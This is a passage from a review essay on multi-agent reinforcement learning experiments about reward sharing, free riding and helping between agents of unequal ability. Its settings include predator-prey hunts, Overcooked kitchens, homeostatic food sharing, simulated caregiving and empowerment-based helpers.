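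The guarantee also applies only to pursuers with equal abilities. If one is faster than the others, swapping their positions changes the rest of the episode, and the proof fails. Grupen's definition of fairness allows maximum speed to affect an agent's performance, but it doesn't specify how many captures the slower pursuers should make.

### Predators that pay for their effort

Zhao and colleagues wanted to test an idea about why animals hunt in groups. Biologists often suggest that chimpanzees and other species do so because they share the meat. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues have argued instead that each chimpanzee may simply do what is best for itself, given where the others are.

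Groups of predators learned to hunt prey that was also learning, in a space with two obstacles. A predator bit the prey by colliding with it, and one bite in five killed it. Only kills earned the predators a reward. Each predator also received a penalty proportional to the force it used to move, and it always received this penalty in full, however the group divided the reward.

A predator's share of each kill was proportional to

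(d_i + 1 − k)^(−s)

where d_i is its distance from the kill, k is the smallest possible distance between two agents, and s is what the researchers call the selfish index. They tried seven values of s, from 0 to 10,000. For a killer and two other predators, standing 0.5 and 1 further away, the formula gives these shares:

| Selfish index | Killer | 0.5 further away | 1 further away |
|---|---|---|---|
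| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The total reward is fixed, so sharing here redistributes it. At settings between the extremes, a predator earns more by standing close to a kill, whether or not it contributed, so any closeness that results is at least partly built into the reward rule.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of predators, the speed of the prey and the penalty for effort. They trained each group for 60,000 episodes of 75 steps, then counted kills per episode against prey picked at random from all the trained prey.

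Selfish predators' kills increased roughly linearly with group size. Predators that shared equally made no more kills in larger groups, and sometimes fewer. In groups of six, kills rose steadily with the selfish index. Every group made fewer kills when prey were faster, but the most selfish predators did best at every speed.

The cost of effort had the largest effect. Once the cost ratio, the amount charged per unit of force, reached 0.01, equal sharers earned nothing, while selfish predators still hunted well at the highest cost tested. The reason is probably free riding, since an equal sharer that stays still saves effort and still gets a full share of whatever the others kill. The total force each group used supports this explanation. Equal sharers almost stopped moving as soon as there was a small cost, whereas selfish predators cut back much less.

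Zhao and colleagues also conclude, in this paper and in a later journal version, *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022), that coordination through sharing is not a Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In the earlier paper, the evidence comes from retraining predators that had learned to hunt under individual reward. These predators trained for another 60,000 episodes, either with individual reward again or with equal sharing. Those retrained with sharing made significantly fewer kills.

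The drop in kills occurred both at a cost ratio of 0.02 and at zero cost. Free riding can explain the drop at 0.02 but not at zero, because a predator saves nothing by standing still when movement is free. With no cost and equal shares, all the predators have the same interests. Against fixed prey, any set of policies that earns them the most reward must then be a Nash equilibrium, since no predator could do better without the whole group doing better. The drop at zero cost therefore looks like a learning failure, probably caused by poor credit assignment.

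### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the penalty for effort. Grupen's pursuers can't slow down, so they can't save effort. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about the earlier research they build on, in which predators shared rewards and moved without penalty.

How the groups share rewards also matters. Grupen gives every pursuer the full reward for each capture, while Zhao and colleagues split the reward for each kill. Splitting can change an agent's best policy because it shrinks the reward for kills but not the penalty for effort. Multiplying all of the agent's reward weights by the same positive number would not change that policy.

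Suppose five hunters make 5 kills between them and a sixth would raise the total to 5.4. Each kill is worth 1, hunting costs each hunter 0.3, and all six would make the same number of kills, 0.9 each. The sixth hunter's training return is then:

| Reward scheme | It stays still | It hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Own kills only | 0 | **0.6** |
| Kills split six ways | **0.83** | 0.6 |
| Full reward for every kill | 5 | **5.1** |

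The sixth hunter free rides only when the hunters split the rewards. Free riding gets worse in larger groups because each hunter's share of any extra kill is smaller. This fits the finding that predators that shared equally gained nothing from extra predators.

The example also shows a weakness of individual reward. The sixth hunter makes 0.9 kills but adds only 0.4 to the total, because its teammates would have made the other 0.5. If hunting took effort worth 0.5 kills, the sixth hunter would still hunt under individual reward, even though the group would lose 0.1. Zhao and colleagues measured performance in kills, without subtracting effort, so their results can't show how much of the selfish predators' extra hunting was worth the effort.

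Group size might account for some of the disagreement. Grupen used three pursuers, and sharing was most harmful in Zhao and colleagues' larger groups. A reviewer of *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* observed that its three predators seemed to get the same results with or without sharing, and asked whether "collaboration" was still the right word.

The tasks also differ in how much a selfish hunter can gain from blocking. Grupen's pursuers seek a single capture, so a pursuer that blocks the evader for a teammate usually loses its own chance to make it. Zhao and colleagues' predators can make several kills in an episode, and most bites don't kill, so a predator that cuts off the prey's path may get the next bite itself. Ritz, Ratke and colleagues also found, in *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*,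 that selfish predators could learn to hunt together and to leave enough prey alive for the herd to reproduce.

Differences in the learning algorithm are a less convincing explanation. Grupen's pursuers used DDPG, in which each learner evaluates its own actions separately. Zhao and colleagues used MADDPG, in which each learner also takes account of what the others observe and are likely to do. This should, if anything, make credit assignment easier. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared both algorithms on three predators with a single group reward and no penalty for effort, and MADDPG learned faster than DDPG. A third method, which credits each predator according to its contribution, learned fastest and needed about 25 steps per capture. The prey moved at random, so the task was much easier.

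Grupen's gradual slowing of the pursuers may have mattered more than the algorithm, but it can't explain the gap between mutual and individual reward, because both groups were slowed this way. A direct test would let Grupen's pursuers choose their speed, penalize them for effort, and compare full rewards with split ones. If the account above is right, pursuers with full rewards should keep working together under effort penalties that make pursuers with split rewards give up.

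### Hunters of unequal speed

Researchers studying unequal hunters have recently aimed mostly to build teams that work, so they tend to design the roles themselves. *OGR-MARL* (Mao, Wang and Peng, 2026) simulates four unmanned boats chasing an evader through a port. Only the two fast interceptors can capture the evader, but they can see just 8 units around them, while the two slow scouts can see 180.

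| | Interceptor | Scout | Evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed | 10.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Sensing range | 8 | 180 | – |
| Can capture | Yes | No | – |

Each boat trained on a mixture of its own reward and the team's average, the same form as OpenAI Five's team spirit, so the weight matrix was symmetric. Each boat's own reward also included a term for its role, which encouraged scouts to keep the evader in view and interceptors to close in. Hand-written rules also gave each boat a task suited to its type, such as searching or blocking, and the program blended the action from these rules with the learned one.

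The best version captured the evader in 75% of 100 test episodes, compared with 51% without the role term. The rules alone had a capture rate of 35%, and four standard learning algorithms without the blended rules had rates between 1% and 16%. The scouts' support was therefore largely designed. Even the 51% result doesn't show that roles emerged from unequal abilities, because scouting was still built into the scouts' rules.

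Seeing the evader was also not enough. Scouts had it in view 74% of the time in failed episodes, compared with 51% in successful ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was the interceptors' final approach. Time spent tracking the evader is therefore a poor measure of how much a scout contributes.

Mao and colleagues varied neither the speeds of their boats nor how much reward the boats shared, so the experiment can't separate the effects of ability from those of the sharing weights. The two types of boat also differed in three ways at once: speed, sight and the ability to capture. A simple next step would be to give Grupen's three pursuers different speeds and see whether the fastest becomes the capturer.

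In another simulation, the hunters divided the work by choosing different speeds. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three drones to catch an agile target. In one example, a drone sped up to make the first attempt while the other two approached more slowly, ready to try again if it failed. Attempts by a single drone were rare and usually failed.

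### Helping, hovering and free riding among hunters

| Behaviour | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Two of Grupen's pursuers steer the evader towards a third | Helping |
| Grupen's individually rewarded pursuers stop chasing effectively | A learning failure, since they get no share of the captures |
| Zhao and colleagues' equal sharers stop moving | Free riding, as long as somebody still hunts |
| Zhao and colleagues' selfish predators hunt together | The selfish baseline, so not helping as defined here |
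| Mao and colleagues' scouts track the evader | Support, but largely designed |
| Two drones hang back during the first attempt | Possibly hovering, and helping if their presence raises the first drone's chances |

The steering looks most like help when the pursuers are slower than the evader, because the capturer makes captures that selfish pursuers mostly fail to make. When the pursuers are faster, one can succeed alone, and some of the capturer's extra captures may be ones that its teammates gave up. Grupen doesn't report each pursuer's captures under shared and individual rewards, which would show how much each one gained or lost.

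Coordinated movement isn't good evidence of helping either. In the same dissertation, Grupen describes pursuers that each ran straight at the evader and ended up in a triangle around it. A coordination measure based on the pursuers' movements counted this as teamwork, though each pursuer was following its own greedy rule.

None of these experiments clearly shows hovering. A pursuer that stays close to a teammate might be blocking an escape route, waiting for a second chance or doing nothing useful. Researchers could test this by removing one supporting pursuer at a time after training and counting the captures again. If the number doesn't fall, that pursuer wasn't contributing. Grupen's game could easily contain such pursuers, because moving carries no penalty, so a pursuer loses nothing by merely following the others.

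## Working with less able partners in a shared kitchen

Most of the hunting experiments put hunters of equal ability on the same team. Researchers who want unequal teammates often use Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified research version of the commercial video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns both cooks a reward of 20, whoever did the work.

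Both cooks in Overcooked train on the same reward, so the weight matrix is symmetric. Unless researchers change that, the experiments are evidence about ability, not weights. With a shared reward, the weaker cook also has no return of its own, so these experiments rarely measure helping as defined here. They can show whether an able cook compensates for a weak partner by changing its own work or the partner's so that the pair serves more soup.

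Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained with copies of themselves did much worse when paired with a model of human play. These agents expect their partner to play optimally. In one example, the best plan is for the human to add an onion while the agent serves a finished soup. If the human goes for a dish instead, the agent still expects the human to turn back for the onion, so it keeps heading for a dish too. Agents trained with a model of human play did better. The same pattern appeared with real people, but it was weaker.

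### What an able cook needs to know

In an invented example, each soup takes ten actions to prepare and ten to serve. The able cook acts on every second step. Its partner is just as quick at one job but acts only on every eighth step at the other.

In 400 steps, the able cook could make 10 soups alone. A partner doing its fast job completes half the work for 20 soups, and the able cook has just enough time to do the other half. A partner doing its slow job completes half the work for only 5 soups. The able cook finishes those in 100 steps and makes another 7.5 alone in the remaining 300.

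| Able cook acts on | Alone | Partner at its slow job | Partner at its fast job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second step | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Every step | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the able cook can't tell which job its partner is slow at, it will choose the right arrangement only half the time and average 16.25 soups. Knowing the partner's speeds doesn't help if the able cook can't change who does what. The reward weight doesn't have to cross a threshold here, because under a fully shared reward anything that raises the total is worth doing.

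The second row is capped at 20 soups because the single pot takes 20 steps per soup and there are only 400 steps. The faster cook can reach that cap alone, so training doesn't reward it for learning anything about its partner.

### Building partners with different speeds

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether an agent would learn to represent its partner's abilities when no part of its training required this. They built each partner from two pretrained, frozen networks, one that put ingredients in the pot and one that served soup.

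A cooldown, the number of steps between actions, set the partner's speed at each job. A partner with cooldowns of 1 and 9 was quick with ingredients and slow at serving. The program drew both cooldowns from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 during training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in the tests. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe the test partners as unseen, though 2 and 3 are in both lists.

The learning agent had a cooldown of 2 at both jobs. Its policy was a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next and can use it as memory. At every step, the agent could also choose which job its partner worked on. It trained for 15 million steps and received a reward for each soup. During the first 5 million steps, it also received a fading bonus for loading and starting the pot. The reward had no term for the partner's speed, so any representation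 of that speed emerged from training.

One of the three comparison agents had no memory, and another had a memory but trained with only one partner. The third trained with varied partners but couldn't choose their jobs, so the program switched the partner's job halfway through to let the agent see both.

Across five small kitchens, the full agent earned more than both the agent without memory and the agent trained with a single partner. Its partners also spent more of their time on whichever job they were faster at.

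### Reading the partner's speed from memory

Mon-Williams and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the agents remembered. A linear probe is a very simple model, used here to predict the partner's speed at one job from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. They recorded 20 episodes with each of 46 partners in every kitchen, trained the probes on 16 of the 20 and tested them on the other four.

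At the start of an episode, the probes were no more accurate than one trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents with a memory, most of all for the full agent. It was lowest for the agent that couldn't choose its partner's job, lower even than for the agent that had trained with only one partner. Being able to choose the partner's job seems to have affected what ended up in memory more than training with different partners did.

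The probes were trained on other episodes with the same 46 partners, so they show that the hidden state distinguishes between these partners, but not that a probe would work on a new one. They also can't show that the agent uses this information. Its job assignments suggest that it does, as does a test in which a partner who was fast with ingredients was replaced halfway through a 600-step episode by one who was fast at serving. Soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its partner from mostly ingredients to mostly serving. However, Mon-Williams and colleagues kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so it isn't clear how reliably this behaviour appears.

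When the agent's cooldown was shorter than 2, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's properties, as in the second row of the soup table, while a slower agent struggled to learn a good policy. The paper gives no figures for this, but the result suggests that a larger speed advantage can make an able agent adapt less to a slow partner, even when they share rewards fully.

An agent can also compensate without giving orders. In another experiment, the partner only loaded ingredients, and its competence depended on how often it acted at random. The "blind" learning agent could sense only its own position, its orientation and what it was holding. With memory and varied training partners, it averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 after training with one partner and 1.08 without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues expected the agent to take on more of the work when its partner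 was erratic. The averages cover three nearly perfect partners and three nearly random ones, so they don't show how much of the gain came from compensating for the weak ones.

### Other ways to learn about a partner

An agent can learn to represent its partner's skill even when it has no control over the partner's job. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a cooking agent in many different kitchens, with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training. The agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. Its internal representation came to reflect the partner's skill level, and removing the prediction task made it worse at working with new partners. In games with 73 people, the full agent earned more than agents from five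 other methods. This representation is less clearly emergent than the one in Mon-Williams and colleagues' experiment, because the training directly rewarded anticipating the partner.

Memory and varied partners aren't always enough for an agent to adapt to a new partner. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that learn from recordings of other agents' play and are meant to adapt to a new partner from the history of their interaction. In a harder kitchen, with a limited view and changing recipes, models paired with unfamiliar partners often did worse than random baselines and didn't improve as the interaction went on. Part of the reason may be that they had learned from recordings rather than from their own trial and error.

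### Estimating what a partner cannot do

A partner may lack a skill altogether. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner in Overcooked by ten capabilities, such as chopping or handling onions, each of which the partner either has or lacks. The researchers built their agent to estimate these capabilities, so its model of the partner did not emerge on its own.

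After each task, the program samples 500 possible sets of capabilities for the partner and plans how the two cooks would have done the task with each set. It keeps the sets whose plans resemble what happened, and infers that the partner has the capabilities that appear often in those sets. An earlier agent, in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), estimated how rational its partner was and adjusted its actions to match.

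Tisnikar and colleagues simulated three types of partner. The first couldn't pick up vegetables, the second couldn't chop or deliver, and the third couldn't handle plates or deliver. After five tasks, the agent's estimates of its partner's capabilities were wrong 18% to 20% of the time. The agent's plans gave the partner far fewer jobs it couldn't do. But the partner could overrule the agent when their plans conflicted. The first two types did so about as often as before, and the third only a little less often.

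The same method worked much better in a household tidying game, where the costs of different actions favoured particular plans. Corrections fell from about 75% of actions to below 30% with a fairly able partner, and below 5% with a less able one. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest that the method did worse in the kitchen because many plans there were equally good. Small differences in capability can then lead to qualitatively different behaviour, and knowing a partner's capabilities correctly isn't enough to predict which plan it will follow. They didn't measure this effect separately.

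It is also hard to infer what a cook can't do from what it doesn't do, since a cook that never delivers may be unable to or may have left the job to its partner. Fifteen people played 225 episodes under the same three sets of restrictions, and their play rarely matched the single plan that the program compared it with. A second version compared their play with up to 50 plans. The table gives the share of capabilities that each version got wrong.

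| The player cannot | One plan | Many plans |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Chop or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The improvement is large, but the errors are still high. The players in the first and last rows each lacked three of the ten capabilities, so assuming they could do everything would give an error of 0.3.

### Whether the weaker cook gains

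The weaker cook can lose reward even when the pair serves more soup. If only the cook who served a soup were rewarded for it, moving a slow server to the onions would raise the pair's total but leave that cook with no reward.

Bhati, Gottipati and colleagues recorded each cook's own reward, though both cooks trained on the total, in *Curriculum Learning for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They paired a new learner with a frozen teammate saved after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 episodes of training. The pair reached the highest total soonest with the least trained teammate, but the learner's own reward was close to zero. Bhati and colleagues conclude that the learner had become a lazy agent.

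The learner may have been free riding, but the reward came on delivery, so it would also have earned nothing if it had helped a great deal by loading every onion and leaving the serving to its teammate. Removing the learner after training and counting the soups again would distinguish these two cases. The amount of training is also only a rough measure of skill.

Some pairs do well with one cook doing nearly everything. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), two small language models earned a high team reward without ever passing anything to each other, in a kitchen where each could reach all the supplies. One loaded onions in about 69% of its choices and also handled the later stages, while the other waited in about 72% of its choices.

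The Samaritan's dilemma can't arise in the experiments by Mon-Williams and colleagues, because a frozen partner can't learn to stop working when an able cook covers for it. In the experiment by Bhati and colleagues, only the teammate was frozen, so the learner could still come to rely on it.

### Cooks with different attitudes

Some researchers have varied the cooks' rewards instead of their abilities. *Emergent Collective Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Attitudes*, a 2026 conference abstract by Liebana, Lozano Iglesias and colleagues, describes simulations inspired by Overcooked in which agents have individualistic, competitive or cooperative rewards. Different combinations of these attitudes led to qualitatively different collective behaviour, and the same attitude could produce different policies depending on the attitudes of the other agents. The researchers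 found this both in the simulations and in a simpler mathematical model, and they call the results preliminary.

One would expect this if each agent learns a best response. A selfish cook might specialise in serving when a cooperative partner keeps the pot full, but have to guard the pot from a competitive partner. An agent's own row of the weight matrix therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will help. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't report which combinations produced which behaviour.

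Learning about a partner also does little to make up for giving its reward little weight. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), which isn't set in a kitchen, learning about a cooperative partner raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to at most 52.8%. Agents that gave little weight to the partner's outcome mostly didn't cooperate, even after learning that the partner did.

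Giving weight to a partner's reward doesn't help much either if the agent is wrong about what earns that reward. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's kitchen, three chefs were rewarded for delivering, for cooking or for both, and the AI partner had to infer this from 1,000 recordings of them working in pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the chef's return was 0.025 when the recordings covered all three pairs of chefs. It was 0.33 when they covered only one pair, because it is harder to tell what a chef wants from how it behaves with a single colleague. A partner that misjudges this could do harm by working hard. For example, if a chef is rewarded only for delivering, a partner that delivers the soup takes that reward away.

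## Helpers whose reward comes from the agent they help

In most of the kitchen experiments, both cooks trained on the same reward. Other researchers have made the able agent's reward depend on how the other agent fares, but not the reverse. Some tie that reward to the other agent's internal state, some to its success at a task, and some to how many options it has. The choice matters because a helper may learn to increase the quantity it is rewarded for without helping the other agent.

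### Being affected by a partner's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2025) based the first experiment in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* on studies of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and chooses at every step between eating it and passing it to a partner. The partner can only eat what it receives. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

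The possessor's reward comes from homeostasis, which means keeping an internal state close to a set point. A number called the drive, D, measures how far the agent is from that point. It is 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when energy is low, and the reward is proportional to how much D falls from one step to the next. To couple the two agents, Yoshida and Man changed the possessor's drive to

D = D_possessor + 0.5 · D_partner

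Because the reward depends only on changes in D, this gives the possessor a weight of 1 on its own reward and 0.5 on its partner's, the same weights the fast agent has under one-way sharing in the first table of weights.

Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the possessor, with 20 runs of each. They call observing the partner's energy "cognitive empathy" and being affected by it "affective empathy".

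| | No coupling | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Can't observe the partner's energy | Rarely passes food | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Can observe it | Rarely passes food | Passes food more often when the partner's energy is low |

The payoffs explain why observation alone wasn't enough. When the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, passing the food lowers the partner's drive by 2.94, with a 10% chance that the possessor's own drive rises by the same amount. If only the next step counts, passing is therefore worthwhile at any weight above 0.1. At a weight of 0 it is never worthwhile, however well the possessor can observe the partner, so the design nearly guarantees that help disappears without coupling. The experiment does show that a learner can find the sharing policy when the weight is positive, and that information about the partner makes the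 help more precise.

An uncoupled possessor whose energy stays high has no selfish reason to feed its partner. The partner's death ends the episode, but the possessor earns a reward of zero at each step, so it loses nothing. If it had earned a point for every step it survived, as agents did in Baker's Oasis, it might have learned to share without any coupling.

The results were similar in a corridor of five positions, where the possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a partner at the other. Yoshida and Man then hid the partner's energy and let the possessor see only an outward "expression", five numbers calculated from that energy. The possessor learned to decode its own expressions and applied the same decoder to its partner's. The pair survived for an average of 2,147 to 2,812 steps with coupling, depending on the version, compared with 295 to 368 with observation alone.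 A partner that starts at its set point and never eats would die after about 333 steps, so the uncoupled possessors must have given their partners almost no food.

Coupling also prolonged survival when the decoder was random and untrained, with averages of 1,125 to 1,628 steps. This didn't happen in the food-sharing task. Yoshida and Man suggest this may be because energy is a continuous variable in the corridor, but they say more experiments are needed to understand it. A random decoder's output still changes with the partner's energy, so some decoders may also have rewarded feeding by chance, which would fit the wide variation between runs.

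In the last environment, both agents could move and collect food, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to bring food to an injured partner. Both used the same network, so each was coupled to the other, and the difference in ability was temporary. In all these experiments, Yoshida and Man compared only weights of 0 and 0.5 and did not vary the size of the ability gap.

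### How strong the coupling has to be

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, varied the coupling strength in a smaller, hand-built version. Sanyal's agent doesn't learn, but simulates possible sequences of actions and picks the one predicted to give it the best internal state. The partner's distress affects that state through the coupling.

In a one-step task, the agent had 0.55 energy, its partner had 0.20, and there was one item of food. The agent switched from eating to passing when the coupling reached about 0.91. Eating left the two with 0.79 and 0.19, while passing left them with 0.54 and 0.44. The total was 0.98 either way, so passing moved 0.25 from the agent to its partner. With a plain weighted sum, this transfer would be worthwhile at weights above 1, which is close to the threshold Sanyal found.

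The exchange was better in a corridor task, where the helper ended with 0.14 less energy than it would have had without helping, and the partner with 0.25 more. The helper gave help at every positive coupling Sanyal tried, from 0.25 to 1, when moving and staying alive used little energy, but at none of them when these used more. This is neglect, because the partner's distress still affected the helper's reward. The helper planned only ten steps ahead and a delivery took nine, so a longer planning horizon might have changed the result.

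Sanyal also removed the coupling while leaving everything else in place, and separately replaced the partner's energy signal with an incorrect one. Either change stopped the helping in both tasks. These tests establish the cause more clearly than Yoshida and Man's do, but they used a fixed planner, so they don't show what a learning agent would find.

### A simulated caregiver

Helping someone out of bed takes continuous physical adjustment, unlike feeding, which takes a single action. In *Learning to Assist*, Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) simulated two human bodies, a supporter and a recipient. They weakened the recipient by capping the force of some joints and halving the settings that control how firmly those joints hold a position. Both agents then learned together to imitate recordings of one person helping another.

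The recipient trained on its own reward, r_R, while the supporter trained on an equal mixture:

R_S = ½ r_S + ½ r_R

The sharing is one-way, and the supporter weights both rewards equally. The paper also writes the overall objective as the sum of the two agents' training rewards, which, taken literally, would give the recipient a stake in the supporter's reward too.

Much of the help was already specified in other parts of the design:

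| Part of the design | What it encouraged |
|---|---|
| Recordings to imitate | Moving like a person who is helping |
| Contact term | Touching the recipient's upper body with some force once the hands are close |
| Assistance term | Raising the recipient's head and, in bed care, reducing the effort its joints make |
| Moving hand targets | Keeping the hands in the right place relative to the recipient's body |

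Closeness, touch and lifting were therefore not emergent. At most, the supporter learned for itself where to hold the recipient and how hard to push. The contact term could affect this learning. In one example without the term, the supporter copied inaccurate hand positions from the recording so closely that it pressed down on the recipient, who fell.

Shibata and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn. They counted an attempt as successful if both bodies stayed within half a metre of the recorded motion.

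| | Helping up | Bed care | Bed care, recipient 50% heavier | Bed care, hip strength halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75% | 86% | 68% | 73% |
| No moving hand targets | 83% | 85% | 49% | 63% |
| No contact term | 82% | 98% | 56% | 28% |
| No pretrained movement skills | 0% | 19% | – | – |

Removing the contact term improved results with recipients like those in training, but made results much worse with weaker recipients. A supporter that mostly copies the recording can probably succeed as long as the recipient does enough of the work. In most of the successes behind the 19% in the bottom row, the recipient touched the supporter's waist and used the reaction force to lift itself, so that figure isn't evidence of help either.

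The ablations never removed the half-share of the recipient's reward, so they don't show whether it had any effect. Removing it wouldn't produce a selfish baseline, because the assistance term makes the supporter's own reward depend on the recipient's head height. The best evidence that the recipients benefited is indirect. Shibata and colleagues discarded recordings that one body could follow alone, so the remaining ones probably required support.

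Receiving help also seems to be partly a skill. When the researchers trained the recipient first and then froze it, success at helping up was 62%, against 75% when both learned together. The two right-hand columns of the table are evidence about ability, since the weights stayed the same. But those columns don't show how a supporter would learn to treat a weaker recipient, because Shibata and colleagues changed the recipient only after training.

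*Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated care tasks for a robot and a person, gives both agents the same reward, so its weight matrix is symmetric. It simulates tremors, weak joints and a limited range of motion. In its scratching task, the reward activates only when the robot's hand is close to the target, another case of a reward that specifies closeness.

### Helping by giving another agent more choice

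Coupling agents through hunger or task reward requires someone to specify what is good for the agent being helped. *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (2021) describes an attempt to relax this requirement. A helper changed the environment around another agent and earned a reward when that agent succeeded. The helper had to infer the other agent's goal from its behaviour, but training still required a signal of success.

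*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) trains a helper on the amount of choice available to another agent, the leader, and gives no direct weight to the leader's reward. The idea is that having more options is useful for most goals, so the helper can improve the leader's chances of reaching its goal without knowing what that goal is.

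They measured choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, which is higher when the leader could end up in many states with similar probability. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much easier to calculate.

In a small grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the leader alongside a randomly moving helper, then fixed the leader's policy and trained the helper. Helpers learned to hold the door open if they looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's future choices, but not if they had short horizons and discounted heavily.

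In another version, the door was always open and the apple lay in a narrow dead end, so the leader could reach it without help if nothing blocked the path. When the discount factor was high, helpers with a long horizon kept out of the way, but helpers with a short horizon stood at the entrance and blocked the leader. A dead end offers few options, so keeping the leader out increased its choice, even though it could no longer reach the apple.

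An earlier method by Yuqing Du and colleagues, which maximised a related quantity called empowerment, had the same difficulty. Its helper opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps and left the dead end clear only with horizons of one or two. Of the horizons from one to twelve steps, only a two-step horizon worked in both cases. A helper trained on the leader's actual reward succeeded every time.

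Training a helper on the leader's choice worked better in larger games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader got 4% of the normalised reward with a partner that moved at random and 94% with a cooperative one. A helper trained on the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward.

In the tag experiment, Franzmeyer and colleagues had three adversaries chase a leader slowed to 70% of its usual speed. They added three helpers that had the same top speed as the leader and were invisible to both the leader and the adversaries. The helpers learned to defend the leader, and the adversaries caught it less often than when the helpers trained on the leader's own reward.

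Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the indirect objective did better because the leader's choice gave helpers feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward gave a large penalty only when an adversary caught the leader. If so, the advantage came from easier credit assignment rather than from choice being a better description of what the leader needed.

Choice also worked in a game without movement, where a helper distributed three types of resource between two agents with different preferences. The agents failed to get what they wanted about 8% of the time, roughly the same as with a helper trained on their rewards. When the resources were distributed at random, they failed 34% of the time.

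The helpers in the foraging and tag games had more information than the paper's title suggests. Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the leader's immediate choice from its trained policy rather than having the helper estimate it by watching. That policy reflects the leader's goal, though it doesn't contain the goal explicitly.

Immediate choice is also hard to tell apart from indecision. Suppose a leader has five possible actions, takes the right one 90% of the time, and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other four. Its immediate choice is 29% of the maximum, while a leader that doesn't know what to do and picks all five equally often reaches 100%. In the foraging and tag games, higher immediate choice was associated with higher reward, but a helper could in principle raise this measure by keeping a leader away from places where the best action is obvious.

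### Options that serve no goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that the problem is more general than a badly chosen horizon. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next, regardless of what the agent wants. If the environment has no randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different courses of events the agent can bring about.

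Suppose a helper can give a person one of two control panels. The first has ten light switches, which allow 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits of empowerment. The second has four buttons, each of which opens a door to one of the four things the person might want, and provides 2 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment installs the light switches, even if the person doesn't care about the lights.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure based on goals:

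I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

Here C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, and ζ is at least 1. With the doors, all four probabilities are 1 and I is 2. With the lights, they are all 0 and I falls to minus infinity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a high enough I guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, but that high empowerment guarantees nothing about I. In simulated random environments, measures of this kind were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

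The goal-based measure requires the designer to list the goals a person might have and predict how the person would pursue each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself, and they note that a helper could exploit the choice of goals on the list.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming assistants. It trains a language model to write the longest stretch of text that another model can predict well enough, and to leave the rest to the person. The assistant writes routine code, and the programmer makes the design decisions. This rule explicitly limits what the assistant takes over, whereas in other experiments the amount left to the helped agent was a result of training.

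### The helped agent that stops acting

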